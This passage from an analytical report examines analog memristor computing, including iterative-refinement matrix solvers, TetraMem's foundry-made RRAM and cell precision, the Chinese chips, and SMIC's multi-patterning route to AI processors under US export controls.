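2. The precise circuit multiplies that solution by A and compares the result with b.
3. The rough circuit solves the same equations again, with the shortfall in place of b. Its answer is a correction.
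4. The system adds the correction to the solution and returns to step 2.

Take two equations whose exact solution is x = 1 and y = 1:

2.1x + y = 3.1

x + y = 2

Suppose the rough circuit can store only whole numbers, so it stores 2.1 as 2. It solves 2x + y = 3.1 and x + y = 2, and gets x = 1.1 and y = 0.9. The precise circuit stores 2.1 correctly, as a 2 in one array and a 1 in another whose output is divided by ten. Using the rough circuit's x and y, it computes a total of 3.21 for the first equation, which is 0.11 too high, and the correct total for the second. The rough circuit then solves for a correction that lowers the first total by 0.11 and leaves the second unchanged. It gets −0.11 for x and +0.11 for y.

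| Round | x | y | First equation gives | Error in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.21 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 3.089 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 3.1011 | 0.001 |

The error shrinks tenfold in each round, although the rough circuit never improves.

The method fails on some equations. If the first equation is 1.2x + y = 2.2 and the rough circuit stores 1.2 as 1.1, the storage error is again 0.1 and the exact solution is again 1 and 1. But the two equations are now so alike that a small error changes their solution a lot. The first round gives x = 2, the second gives x = 0, and the estimates keep alternating between the two. Mathematicians call such equations ill-conditioned. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* warns that they may need preconditioning, a transformation that makes the equations less alike before the circuit solves them.

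On hardware, the team solved 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision, according to NetEase's *突破瓶颈!我国成功研制新型芯片*. The relative error fell by an average of roughly fivefold per round, reaching around 10⁻⁷ after ten rounds, which is close to the smallest step a 24-bit number can represent. This precision requires more memory, because at 3 bits per cell each 24-bit number in the matrix takes eight cells.

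Large matrices don't fit on one array, because small errors add up along the wires and manufacturers can't reliably make very large arrays. *BlockAMC* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting the matrix into smaller blocks. One split turns a 16 × 16 matrix, for example, into four 8 × 8 blocks. The circuits solve for half of the unknowns, use multiplication to work out what remains for the other half, and combine the results. These steps run one after another, so a large problem loses some of the speed of solving in a single step.

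### From 16 equations to a thousandfold speedup

The team tested the chip on signal detection for wireless networks. A base station with many antennas receives signals from several phones at once, and each antenna picks up a different mixture. Given how strongly each phone's signal reaches each antenna, the station can separate the signals by solving a set of equations. Sun's group had worked on such problems for years, and *Realizing Ultra-Fast and Energy-Efficient Baseband Processing Using Analogue Resistive Switching Memory* (2022) reports an RRAM experiment with two transmitting and two receiving antennas. With the new chips, the group matched the detection performance of 32-bit digital processors after three rounds of correction.

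The famous speed figure comes from the paper's statement that the approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of the best digital processors at the same precision. Bela, in *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU*, adds the condition "with future improvements". Live Science omitted the condition and wrote that, after some adjustments, the device "trounced" the H100.

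According to NetEase, the solver overtakes a single core of a high-end GPU at 32 × 32 matrices and reaches more than 1,000 times the throughput of top digital processors at 128 × 128. Both sizes are larger than the 16 × 16 matrices the team solved on hardware, and a 128 × 128 matrix has 64 times as many entries. NetEase also repeats the claim that the chip can do a GPU's full day of work in about a minute, which restates the 1,000-fold projection.

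A thousandfold lead over a GPU also seems to depend on the GPU running far below its rated speed. A digital processor using the standard method needs about ⅔ × 128³, or 1.4 million, operations to solve 128 equations. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so at full speed it would take 21 nanoseconds. The analog circuit is likely to take about as long, since Zuo, Sun and Huang (2022), in *Extremely-Fast, Energy-Efficient Massive MIMO Precoding with Analog RRAM Matrix Computing*, simulated a related circuit that took up to 20 nanoseconds on a smaller wireless problem. GPUs run far below their rated speed on a single small matrix because each step of the calculation has to wait for the previous one. A user with thousands of separate matrices could process them together and recover much of the lost speed.

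The solver also has to write each new matrix into its cells. At the write speed estimated for NeuRRAM, writing a 128 × 128 matrix one cell at a time would take 0.9 seconds, and longer with bit slicing, which multiplies the number of cells. Parallel writing would greatly shorten this, but the solver is still most useful when it can reuse one matrix for many solutions. Wireless detection partly meets this condition, since a station can separate many successive signals with the same matrix until the phones move.

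Even so, the result is not trivial. TrendForce's *Chinese Scientists Developed a Novel Chip, Crossing a Century-Old Hurdle* reports that the chip improves the precision of traditional analog computing by five orders of magnitude. Poor precision was a main reason digital computers displaced analog ones, and the team overcame it with 3-bit cells made in a 40-nm foundry process. However, a solver that handles 16 equations is still far from a useful product. According to Live Science, the team next aims to build larger, fully integrated chips.

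### Why a language model needs something else

Generating text with a language model involves multiplying known weights by a known input, not solving equations. Sun himself draws this distinction in NetEase's account, saying that many other groups work on matrix multiplication, the core of AI inference (the running of a trained model), while his group works on solving matrix equations.

The correction procedure doesn't carry over to multiplication either. The solver can check an answer because b is given. In a language model, the product is the unknown, so the chip has nothing to compare it with. The team's precise multiplying circuit could in principle run a model's layers, but it would then be another memristor array, with the usual overheads of converters, writing and area, and at full precision it would use eight cells per weight. Many language models run well with 4-bit weights, so they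 gain little from that precision, but running them requires far more capacity. A 16 × 16 matrix has 256 entries, whereas a single weight matrix in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 can have 4,096 × 4,096, or almost 17 million.

Training offers a closer connection. Ordinary training methods look at the slope of the model's error and move each weight downhill. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, which tells them how far to move. They find the step s by solving

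H × s = −g

where g is the slope and H is a matrix of curvatures. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* cites work in which analog inversion circuits did this part of the job and cut training time considerably compared with purely digital methods. For a model with a billion weights, though, the full H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so practical methods replace it with smaller matrices for each layer. In a large model even those can be thousands of entries wide, and they change during training, so the chip would have to keep rewriting them. The multiplications that make up most of the work would still need a GPU or something like it.

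According to the machine-learning part of the same article, which Sun also co-wrote, inference rather than training may account for more than 90% of the energy and cost of AI at scale. Sun expects his chip to supplement existing processors, with CPUs still in overall control and GPUs still doing the multiplication. Besides second-order training, TrendForce lists 6G base stations and small devices among the uses Sun foresees.

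### Other Chinese chips on older processes

Three other Chinese chips have drawn similar headlines. Each does a different job from the matrix solver, and none runs a large language model.

| Chip | Year | Process | Demonstrated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's learning chip | 2023 | 130 nm | Steering a small vehicle, recognising images and speech |
| Tsinghua's ACCEL | 2023 | 180 nm (electronic part) | Sorting images into a few classes |
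| Peking University's matrix solver | 2025 | 40 nm | Solving 16 × 16 equations, wireless detection |
| Peking University's phase-change chip | 2026 | 40 nm | Reconstructing the surface of the brain |

Training on memristors is hard because writes are slow and damage the cells. Tsinghua University's learning chip, published in *Science* in 2023, addresses this by simplifying the updates. Exact training would calculate how far each weight should move and then pulse the cell until it got there. The Tsinghua chip calculates only the direction of the change, ignores errors below a threshold, and applies a pulse without checking the result. The team estimated that learning would take about 3% of the energy a specialised digital chip would use. The networks were small, and the chip mostly adapted them to new conditions, such as a new speaker, which is useful in a robot but far from training a large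 model from scratch.

ACCEL, described in *Nature* the same year, computes mostly with light. Light from a scene passes through a patterned plate that bends and mixes it, in effect multiplying the image by a large fixed matrix. Light sensors turn the result into currents, and an analog circuit finishes the classification. The team reported 4.6 quadrillion operations per second, more than twice the H100's rating for 8-bit numbers. But light passing through the plate accounts for more than 99% of those operations, and the plate's pattern can't be changed after it is made. ACCEL correctly sorted photographs into three classes 82% of the time. Neither figure measures the ability to load new weights or handle inputs other than images, both of which a processor for language models needs.

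The 2026 chip computes with conductance drift, which is a defect in HERMES. Yang Yuchao's team at Peking University and Song Zhitang's at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that the drift is predictable enough over a certain period to use in calculations, according to Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026). The chip combines a neural network with equations that describe change over time. To reconstruct the folds of the brain, such a system moves a surface in many small steps, checking the error after each and adjusting the length of the next. A conventional processor has to fetch and store intermediate values throughout. In the 2026 chip, the drifting devices do part of that work, while other phase-change cells store the network's weights and multiply by them.

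Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that a 40-nm chip, with arrays occupying only 0.28 square millimetres, reconstructs brain surfaces up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, at 2.12 milliseconds per iteration. It is also 4 to 36 times faster than specialised digital chips and uses 12 to 25 times less power. The smaller speedup over specialised chips suggests that much of the advantage over the A100 comes from building a chip for one kind of job, which a designer can also do with ordinary transistors. Still, the results show that an old process can be good enough for narrow tasks.

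Accurate multiplication would matter more for AI models. Researchers at Nanjing University report an analog chip that multiplies with a typical error of 0.101%, which they call a record. That is far better than the 3- or 4-bit precision of HERMES, but a large model also needs enough capacity.

### Research strategy and export controls

Chinese institutions publish more chip research than those of any other country. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 475,000 articles on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023. About 34% had authors at Chinese institutions, compared with 15% for American ones. The count covers the whole field, so it reflects the size of the research base behind alternative chips but gives little indication of how much work goes into them. It also doesn't measure the output of China's fabs. Darwin3, for example, is a Chinese design made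 by an American foundry.

China's official plans support brain-inspired computing but don't make it the main route to AI hardware. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 listed it under brain science, separately from the programme for integrated circuits. In October 2025, the Communist Party's recommendations for the next plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs across the whole chain of chip production. They also named 6G and brain–computer interfaces among the industries of the future. Sun and Yang recommend their chips for those fields, so both projects fit state priorities even if the chips never compete with GPUs.

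The scientists make similarly modest claims in public. Sun talks about coexistence with GPUs, and Yang, in Guangming Daily, about surgical navigation and early screening for Alzheimer's disease. The argument that new designs could offset the American lead in advanced nodes appears more plainly in commentary such as Caixin Global's. Pursuing such designs is a reasonable long-term bet, because controls on advanced fabs do little to hinder experiments at 40 or 130 nm, and a country with many research groups can try many designs. American officials who rely on those controls have less to fear from the present results. McGuire's case for controlling chipmaking equipment concerns production in volume, and none of these four chips has been shown to be capable of replacing the processors made with that equipment.

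## TetraMem and the move of memristors into commercial foundries

The third premise of the argument for a gap is that manufacturers can produce brain-inspired chips in volume. NeuRRAM and HERMES give little evidence on this, because their designers bought wafers from foundries and added the memristors in research facilities. TetraMem, a Silicon Valley start-up founded in 2018, wants commercial foundries to add the memristors too. Its chips multiply inside arrays of RRAM, and TSMC has made them on two of its mature nodes, 65 nm for the MX100 and 22 nm for the MLX200.

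Several foundries already sell RRAM as ordinary storage, with one bit per cell. TetraMem needs similar cells to hold many stable levels, which makes them much harder to manufacture.

### Building a memristor between the wires

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors monolithically integrated on CMOS*, describe how a commercial manufacturer built memristors for TetraMem on 200-mm wafers. It made the transistors and lower wiring on a 180-nm process and stopped while the tungsten plugs that lead up to the next layer were still exposed. The same production line then added the memristors:

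1. It cleaned the tungsten and deposited platinum on it by sputtering, in which ions knock atoms off a block of metal and onto the wafer. It patterned the platinum into separate bottom electrodes.
2. It covered the electrodes with about 100 nm of insulating silicon dioxide and etched a hole, 240 nm wide, down to each one.
3. It coated the holes with hafnium oxide and a much thinner film of aluminium oxide. For this it used atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film about one layer of atoms at a time.
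4. It sputtered titanium and tantalum on top as the upper electrode.
5. It connected the upper electrodes with ordinary aluminium wiring.

Heat limits what a fab can do at this stage. Fabs make transistors at around 1,000 °C, but finished wiring and the insulation around it generally tolerate only about 400 °C. Sputtering and atomic layer deposition stay below that limit. The memristors must then survive the heat from adding any wiring above them and from soldering the chip to a circuit board.

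Each new cell also needs a strong first pulse, called forming, to create its conducting path. In a test device, Rao and colleagues used 4 volts for this pulse and around 2 volts or less for later ones. Ordinary transistors on a 22-nm chip run at about 1 volt or below, so even 2-volt pulses require larger transistors in the write circuits.

### Masks, cost and yield

A mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one printing step, and the number of extra masks is a rough guide to the cost of a new feature. The American foundry SkyWater offers RRAM on its 130-nm process under licence from the Israeli company Weebit Nano. SkyWater's *Weebit ReRAM* lists two extra masks for it. Tests with the French research institute Leti suggested that one might be enough, according to StorageNewsletter's *Weebit Nano ReRAM Test Results Show Improvements for Technology Manufacturing*. Embedded flash, which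 RRAM would replace, normally needs seven to ten extra masks. TechRadar's *ReRAM is the replacement for NAND flash* puts the added cost of Weebit's process at about 5% per wafer.

These figures come largely from a company that sells the technology, but even a much larger increase in wafer price would matter little. Per unit of area, the H100 is tens to hundreds of times as fast as the mature-node chips that compute in memory, so adding a few per cent to the price of a wafer barely changes the comparison.

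Most of the demand that funds this development comes from outside AI. SemiWiki reported in June 2026 that foundries are looking for a replacement for embedded flash because it becomes harder and more expensive to add below 28 nm. Microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and appliances, need memory to store their programs. A foundry that installs RRAM for microcontroller makers has already paid for most of the equipment it would need to make analog AI chips.

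Companies publish much less about yield, the share of chips that work. The Leti team also reported ways to raise yield by reducing device failures. Rao and colleagues programmed randomly chosen cells on many chips across one wafer and got uniform results, which is encouraging but doesn't measure yield.

Faults also do more harm in an analog chip than in a storage chip, which can switch to spare rows or correct a wrong bit with an error-correcting code. In an analog array, a cell stuck at one value distorts every result from its column. If one cell in a thousand is stuck, an array of 256 by 256 cells has about 66 faults. A network can learn to tolerate some of them, but the faults fall in different places on each chip, so a manufacturer must either keep them rare or adjust the weights chip by chip.

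Writing the weights also adds time to production. The most precise procedure that Rao and colleagues used takes a few milliseconds per cell, so writing a million cells a row at a time takes a few seconds. At that rate, a billion cells would take around an hour. A small sensor chip with a few million cells would take well under a minute, and a chip with several arrays could write them in parallel.

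### Two levels and two thousand

If a one-bit memory counts any reading above 20 µS as 1, a cell set to 40 µS can lose almost half its conductance without causing an error. In an analog array, the same loss would nearly halve the weight. Clarke reports in *TSMC offers 22nm RRAM, taking MRAM on to 16nm* that TSMC's RRAM keeps its data for ten years at 125 °C and survives 10,000 writes. Those are good figures for storing a program, but they don't establish that a foundry cell can hold an analog weight for ten years.

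The number of levels reported for a cell depends heavily on how the team tested it.

| Cells | Levels per cell | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical foundry RRAM | 2 | sold in products |
| SK hynix and TetraMem chip, 65 nm | slightly more than 4 | running a small network |
| Peking University's matrix solver, 40 nm | 8 | solving small sets of equations |
| TetraMem array, 180 nm | 64 | test patterns written by the chip's own circuits |
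| TetraMem single cell, 180 nm | 2,048 | laboratory instruments |

The last figure, equal to 11 bits, was a record for any type of memory when Rao and colleagues published it in *Nature*. They had found that much of the flicker in a cell's current comes from incomplete conducting paths beside the main one. A charge trapped nearby can block such a path and later unblock it. Small pulses of about 0.35 volts complete or remove these paths, which steadies the current.

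To set a level, the equipment first brought the cell within about 50 µS of the target, then made small corrections until it was within 1 µS. It monitored the current for up to ten seconds at a time and applied the small pulses if the current still fluctuated. The 2,048 levels run from 50 to 4,144 µS in steps of 2 µS. The team held three neighbouring levels for 1,000 seconds each without significant overlap.

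The cells could hold so many levels because their conductance range was very wide, but a large array could hardly use that range. At the 0.2 volts used for reading, a cell set to 4,144 µS carries 0.8 milliamperes, so 256 of them on one wire would carry more than 0.2 amperes. NeuRRAM's cells go up to only 40 µS, which fits about 20 levels at the same spacing. When Rao and colleagues wrote a whole array of 65,536 cells, the chip's 6-bit converters limited them to 64 levels. These were 2.34 µS apart, so they spanned only about 150 µS.

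Retention may be easier with a few levels per cell. *MLC (Multi-level Cell) Operation with over 10-year Data-retention* (2025), a joint release by the University of Tokyo and the chipmaker Nuvoton, reports tantalum oxide cells that keep several levels for more than ten years.

### Several rough cells for one precise weight

Designers can also combine imprecise cells to store a number more precisely. *Programming memristor arrays with arbitrarily high precision for analog computing* (*Science*, 2024) describes a method that represents one number as a weighted sum of the values in several cells, using later cells to correct the errors in earlier ones.

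Suppose a weight should be 10 and the first cell ends up at 9.6. The system measures the shortfall of 0.4 and writes 4 to a second cell, whose output counts for a tenth as much. If that cell ends up at 3.8, the total is 9.98. A third cell, counted at a hundredth, can then make up most of the remaining 0.02. Each new cell's target depends on the error measured so far, whereas ordinary bit slicing fixes every cell's target in advance.

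The team used this method to solve several scientific computing problems at high precision on a memristor chip. TetraMem had the chips made in standard commercial foundries, according to USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024). The method reduces capacity, since a weight that takes three cells uses three times as much of the array. Language models need capacity more than precision, so using extra cells to add precision beyond the first few bits is a poor choice for them.

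### A measured chip at 65 nm

The most detailed results from TetraMem's circuits in a working AI chip come from a project with the Korean memory maker SK hynix and the University of Southern California. *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Tom's Hardware) describes the design. SK hynix made the memristors and added them above 65-nm circuits in its own back-end process. The chip has ten computing blocks, nine of them with arrays of 256 by 256 cells and one with a special layout for the filters used in small image-recognition networks.

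Each cell held slightly more than 2 bits, and adding a second set of cells to correct the first raised the precision to about 4 bits. The team ran a network with about 36,000 weights that detects whether a picture contains a person. Its accuracy was 80.36%, the same as that of a 4-bit version in software.

The chip is energy-efficient for such an old process. It reached 21.3 trillion operations per joule at its slower clock speed and 11.9 trillion at its faster one, compared with about 2.8 trillion for the H100. These are peak figures, like those for HERMES, which lost most of its advantage when IBM counted the work outside the arrays. The test network used only six of the ten blocks, and the team did not report the speed of the whole chip.

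Each block peaks at 0.254 trillion operations per second. One pass through a standard array performs 131,072 operations, so it takes about half a microsecond. This is almost exactly as long as a pass takes in HERMES's precise mode. If all ten blocks could run at once, the chip would reach 2.54 trillion operations per second, and matching one H100 would take about 780 chips. At 8 bits, its TPP would be about 20, while the US limit for chips not meant for data centres is 4,800.

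### TetraMem's own products

The MX100 was TetraMem's first evaluation chip. In *TetraMem Integrates Energy-Efficient In-Memory Computing with Andes RISC-V Vector Processor*, TetraMem vice-president Yin (2024) describes a demonstration in which the chip found the centre of a person's pupil, a task used in headsets and driver monitoring. Yin explains that the company added a conventional processor for the steps other than matrix multiplication.

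In May 2026 TetraMem announced that TSMC had made the MLX200 and that the first chips worked. It planned to send evaluation kits to customers in the second half of the year, for uses such as voice processing, wearable devices and always-on sensors. The announcement mentions "consistent functionality across arrays" but includes no figures for accuracy, speed or yield.

The same announcement links the record of thousands of levels to the 65-nm MX100. But according to the *Nature* paper, the transistors were made in a 180-nm process, so the record comes from an older and simpler production line than the ones TSMC uses for either of TetraMem's chips.

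TetraMem's timetable has slipped by years. eeNews Europe's *Analog-in-memory AI processor startup uses memristors* reported that the company expected mass production around the end of 2023. Design & Reuse's *Andes Technology and TetraMem Collaborate to Build Groundbreaking AI Accelerator Chip* gave the second half of 2024 as the date for samples of a 22-nm chip. Such delays are common for chip start-ups, and TetraMem did eventually get working 22-nm silicon. But evaluation kits let customers test a chip before deciding whether to order it, and TetraMem has announced no volume production.

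The chips are also small. *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge* (Pant, 2026) reports on a conversation with TetraMem's chief executive, Glenn Ge, about a 22-nm design with 4 megabytes of RRAM, enough for 8 million 4-bit weights. Pant writes that the chip suits voice and small vision models and isn't designed for large language models.

TetraMem is moving beyond mature nodes with its next chip, the MLX300. The company finished the design in October 2026 and sent it for manufacture on a 12-nm FinFET process, according to RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*. The chip can store up to 64 million 4-bit weights, and TetraMem is aiming for 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule or more. A model with a billion weights would need 16 of these chips, and Phi-4, with 14 billion, would need about 220.

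Under US rules, the MLX300 counts as an advanced-node chip because it uses FinFETs, regardless of its speed. A Chinese fab limited to planar transistors couldn't copy it. TetraMem could have stayed at 22 nm, where its memristors already worked. Its decision to move to FinFETs supports the view of NeuRRAM's designers that analog memristor chips benefit a good deal from finer transistors.

### Who sells memristive memory

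TSMC has the broadest range of RRAM processes. It introduced RRAM at 40 nm in 2019 and then a 22-nm version, which Nordic Semiconductor uses in its nRF54L wireless chips, according to TechInsights' *Advanced TSMC 22ULL Embedded RRAM Chip Unveiled*. Infineon chose TSMC's 28-nm RRAM for its AURIX TC4x car microcontrollers, as SemiMedia reported. Mertens (2025) reports in *TSMC to start developing 6 nm RRAM technology targeting automotive AI applications* that TSMC also plans a 12-nm version and is starting work at 6 nm.

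TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) lists GlobalFoundries, Samsung, UMC, TSMC and several memory and chip companies as having revealed commercial products on 20-nm-class processes. The list combines RRAM with STT-MRAM, a magnetic memory. Weebit has licensed its RRAM to SkyWater, to DB HiTek in South Korea, and to onsemi and Texas Instruments in the United States. *eNVM towards 40nm and beyond* describes eMemory's ready-made RRAM block for chip designers, which is qualified at 40 nm and extended to 22 nm.

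| Manufacturer | Memory | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | RRAM | 40, 28 and 22 nm | in production or qualified |
| TSMC | RRAM | 12 and 6 nm | planned or in development (2025) |
| GlobalFoundries, Samsung, UMC | RRAM or STT-MRAM | 20-nm class | commercial |
| SkyWater | RRAM | 130 nm | offered to customers |
| SK hynix | RRAM | added to 65-nm circuits | research |
| Chinese foundry, probably SMIC | STT-MRAM | not disclosed | on sale since 2025 |

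Fabs can therefore make RRAM in volume at mature nodes, but its analog use is in doubt. Plain one-bit RRAM may even be the better way to store a large model. TechInsights puts the density of TSMC's 22-nm memory blocks at 17.5 bits per square micrometre. At that density, a billion 8-bit weights would take about 460 square millimetres, a little over half the area of an H100, while the same number of weights would fill nearly half a wafer of HERMES chips. The RRAM figure excludes the arithmetic circuits. Such a chip would read its weights and multiply them digitally, so it would lose the energy savings of computing in the array, and its 22-nm logic would still be slow.

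### What Chinese fabs have shown

TechInsights (2025) found that Shanghai Siproin Microelectronics was shipping STT-MRAM, the first new type of memory made in China to go on sale. TechInsights thinks that SMIC probably made the chips and that Chinese MRAM could match the leading manufacturers' products in three to five years.

An STT-MRAM cell has two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator. It conducts better when the layers are magnetized in the same direction than in opposite directions. To make one, a fab has to deposit a stack of extremely thin films between the wiring layers, etch it cleanly and keep it intact through the later steps. A fab that can do this has most of the skills needed to make RRAM. It would still have to learn to form and control conducting paths, and to make cells that hold eight or sixteen levels, since an STT-MRAM cell has only two magnetic states.

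Less is publicly known about RRAM itself in Chinese foundries. InnoStar, a Shanghai RRAM specialist, is the nearest Chinese counterpart to TSMC's memory programme, but neither its output nor SMIC's work on RRAM is well documented. A commercial foundry made Peking University's 40-nm matrix solver, so at least one foundry open to Chinese researchers can make 3-bit cells in small numbers.

A Chinese company could also split production between two fabs. NY CREATES (2024), which runs a non-profit research fab in Albany, New York, announced that TetraMem had moved its process at the Albany fab from 200-mm to 300-mm wafers, the size that 28-nm and 22-nm lines use. The partners split production between Albany and an outside foundry. A fab that made only the memristor layers would need far less equipment than a complete one, and it could take wafers from any planar line whose operator agreed to leave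 the upper layers unfinished.

### Tools and materials

The added steps need machines for sputtering, atomic layer deposition, etching and printing. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands are leading makers of deposition and etching machines, and Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC sell competing ones. No company is the sole supplier of these machines, as ASML is for EUV scanners. Dry scanners can easily print the 240-nm holes in TetraMem's test wafers, so the memristor layers in that design needed no finer printing than the transistors below.

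Weebit Nano's *Is ReRAM expensive to manufacture?* states that the company's process uses materials and equipment already familiar to fabs. The claim is plausible for hafnium oxide, which has been used in many advanced transistors since the 45-nm node. TechInsights' *TSMC vs. Fujitsu* identifies hafnium oxide and tantalum oxide as the switching materials in commercial RRAM, and describes tantalum oxide as stable and durable.

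TetraMem's platinum electrodes are less convenient because platinum is hard to etch and stray atoms of it can damage transistors. Many fabs therefore keep it out of their main lines. Rao and colleagues mention customized materials and recipes, even though the wafers stayed on one production line.

RRAM uses tiny amounts of these materials. A 5-nm film of hafnium oxide covering a 300-mm wafer weighs about 3.4 milligrams. Deposition wastes some material, but only a severe shortage could stop production.

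### Chinese controls on the metals in phase-change memory

PCM, the kind of memristor in HERMES, usually uses an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium as its switching material. China is a major producer of all three, so in principle it could control a chokepoint of its own.

A 2024 notice from China's commerce ministry barred, in principle, exports of germanium and antimony items to the United States. The ministry suspended the ban in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The notice's ban on sales to American military users, or for military purposes, remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). American civilian buyers can therefore get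 germanium and antimony from China for now, although Chinese exporters still need licences for many of these products.

China introduced export licensing for some tellurium products in February 2025, and the suspended clause doesn't cover them. Companies can still export these products, but the government can delay or refuse a license.

Even a full ban would put little pressure on chipmakers. A PCM film 50 nm thick contains only about 20 milligrams of alloy per 300-mm wafer, so a few kilograms would cover many thousands of wafers, even with heavy losses in deposition. A manufacturer could stockpile years of supply or buy from other countries at a higher price. The ban would also affect American developers of PCM, such as IBM, while Chinese fabs would keep their domestic supply. Memristor makers in either country could avoid the ban's effects by using RRAM, which needs none of the three metals.

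## SMIC and the conventional route to AI chips without EUV

A Chinese company that can't import an H100 can get around the restrictions without a memristor chip by buying an ordinary AI processor from Huawei. Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative to Nvidia's products and increasingly relies on SMIC's fabs. SMIC was selling 7-nm chips in 2022 without EUV machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. SMIC's 7-nm-class processes use the same kind of scanner as a 28-nm fab, though they aren't mature nodes.

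### Printing finer lines with an old scanner

The 38-nm limit of an immersion scanner applies to the width of one line. The gap beside the line is just as wide, so a pattern can repeat every 76 nm at best. Engineers call this repeat distance the pitch. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, have a pitch of 32.5 nm. SMIC therefore prints a coarse pattern and derives a finer one from it with films and etching, as the Taiwanese technology blog Kocpc explains. One round, called self-aligned double patterning, works like this:

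1. The scanner prints a row of temporary lines at a pitch it can manage, such as 80 nm.
2. The fab coats them with a thin film, which also covers their sides.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves a narrow strip standing on each side of every line.
4. It removes the temporary lines. Two strips remain for each of them, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. It uses the strips as a mask to etch the layer below, and makes further exposures to cut the pattern wherever the circuit needs a break.

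Repeating double patterning gives quadruple patterning. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3 and inferred that its transistor fins start as lines 128 nm apart and end up 32 nm apart. They also compared N+3 with N6, a 7-nm-class TSMC process that uses some EUV.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
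| Pitch of transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of finest wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of finest wires | quadruple | double |

SMIC packs transistors slightly more tightly than TSMC did on N6. Part of the gain comes from layout changes, such as putting a transistor's electrical contact on top of its gate instead of beside it. The resulting chip is still far from the leading edge. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this gap to Huawei's core designs as well as the older process.

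### Cost and yield

A 7-nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV must double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. It also pays for more masks, films and etching.

Each extra step is another chance for a misaligned pattern or a stray particle to ruin a chip. If each step ruined 1% of the chips, 30 extra steps would leave 74% of them working.

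The most quoted figures for SMIC are that its 5-nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and that its yield may be as low as 20%. Fedasiuk and Torres repeat them from a TechPowerUp article of March 2025, when SMIC had not yet finished the process, so they are early estimates. The process that SMIC later shipped, N+3, doesn't quite fit the 5-nm label. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds it significantly less scaled than the 5-nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC to reach the density of TSMC's 5-nm process only with its next process, N+4, which would need quadruple patterning on more layers.

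Better yield figures are hard to get because a teardown can measure a chip's wires but not its yield. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects "significant yield challenges" from N+3's tightly packed wires. If the 40 to 50% premium is on the price of a wafer, the premium on each working chip is far higher. At 1.45 times the wafer price and a yield of 20% instead of, say, 80%, a working chip would cost 5.8 times as much.

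Huawei has adapted its designs to poor yields. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, reports that the Ascend 910C of 2025 had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Suppose a 665-square-millimetre die has a yield of 20%. D is then 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die on the same wafer is 38%. A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so the change raises the number of good dies from 16 to 54 and doubles the area of usable silicon.

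SMIC can pass the cost of its inefficiency on to customers because they have no alternative supplier. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

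### More computing per wafer than any mature-node chip

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as an H100. That is 1.25 trillion per square millimetre, counting only the area of its two logic dies. The table compares this with mature-node chips for which whole-chip figures exist. The last column assumes that 20% of the Ascend dies work and that all of the other chips do.

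| Chip | Process | TOPS per mm² | Ascend 950's lead | Lead at 20% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | 1.25 | | |
| NOR flash chip, 2022 | 40 nm | 0.087 | 14 times | 3 times |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 0.045 | 28 times | 6 times |
| NeuRRAM | 130 nm | 0.005 | 250 times | 50 times |

Even at very low yields, a wafer of ordinary processors from SMIC offers more computation than a perfect wafer of any of these brain-inspired chips. For large models, a government would therefore prefer the conventional route.

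Total output is still small by American standards. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, equal in rated speed to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million processors equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's processors would still have about 5,500 times the combined peak speed of the 70,000 existing SpiNNaker2 chips.

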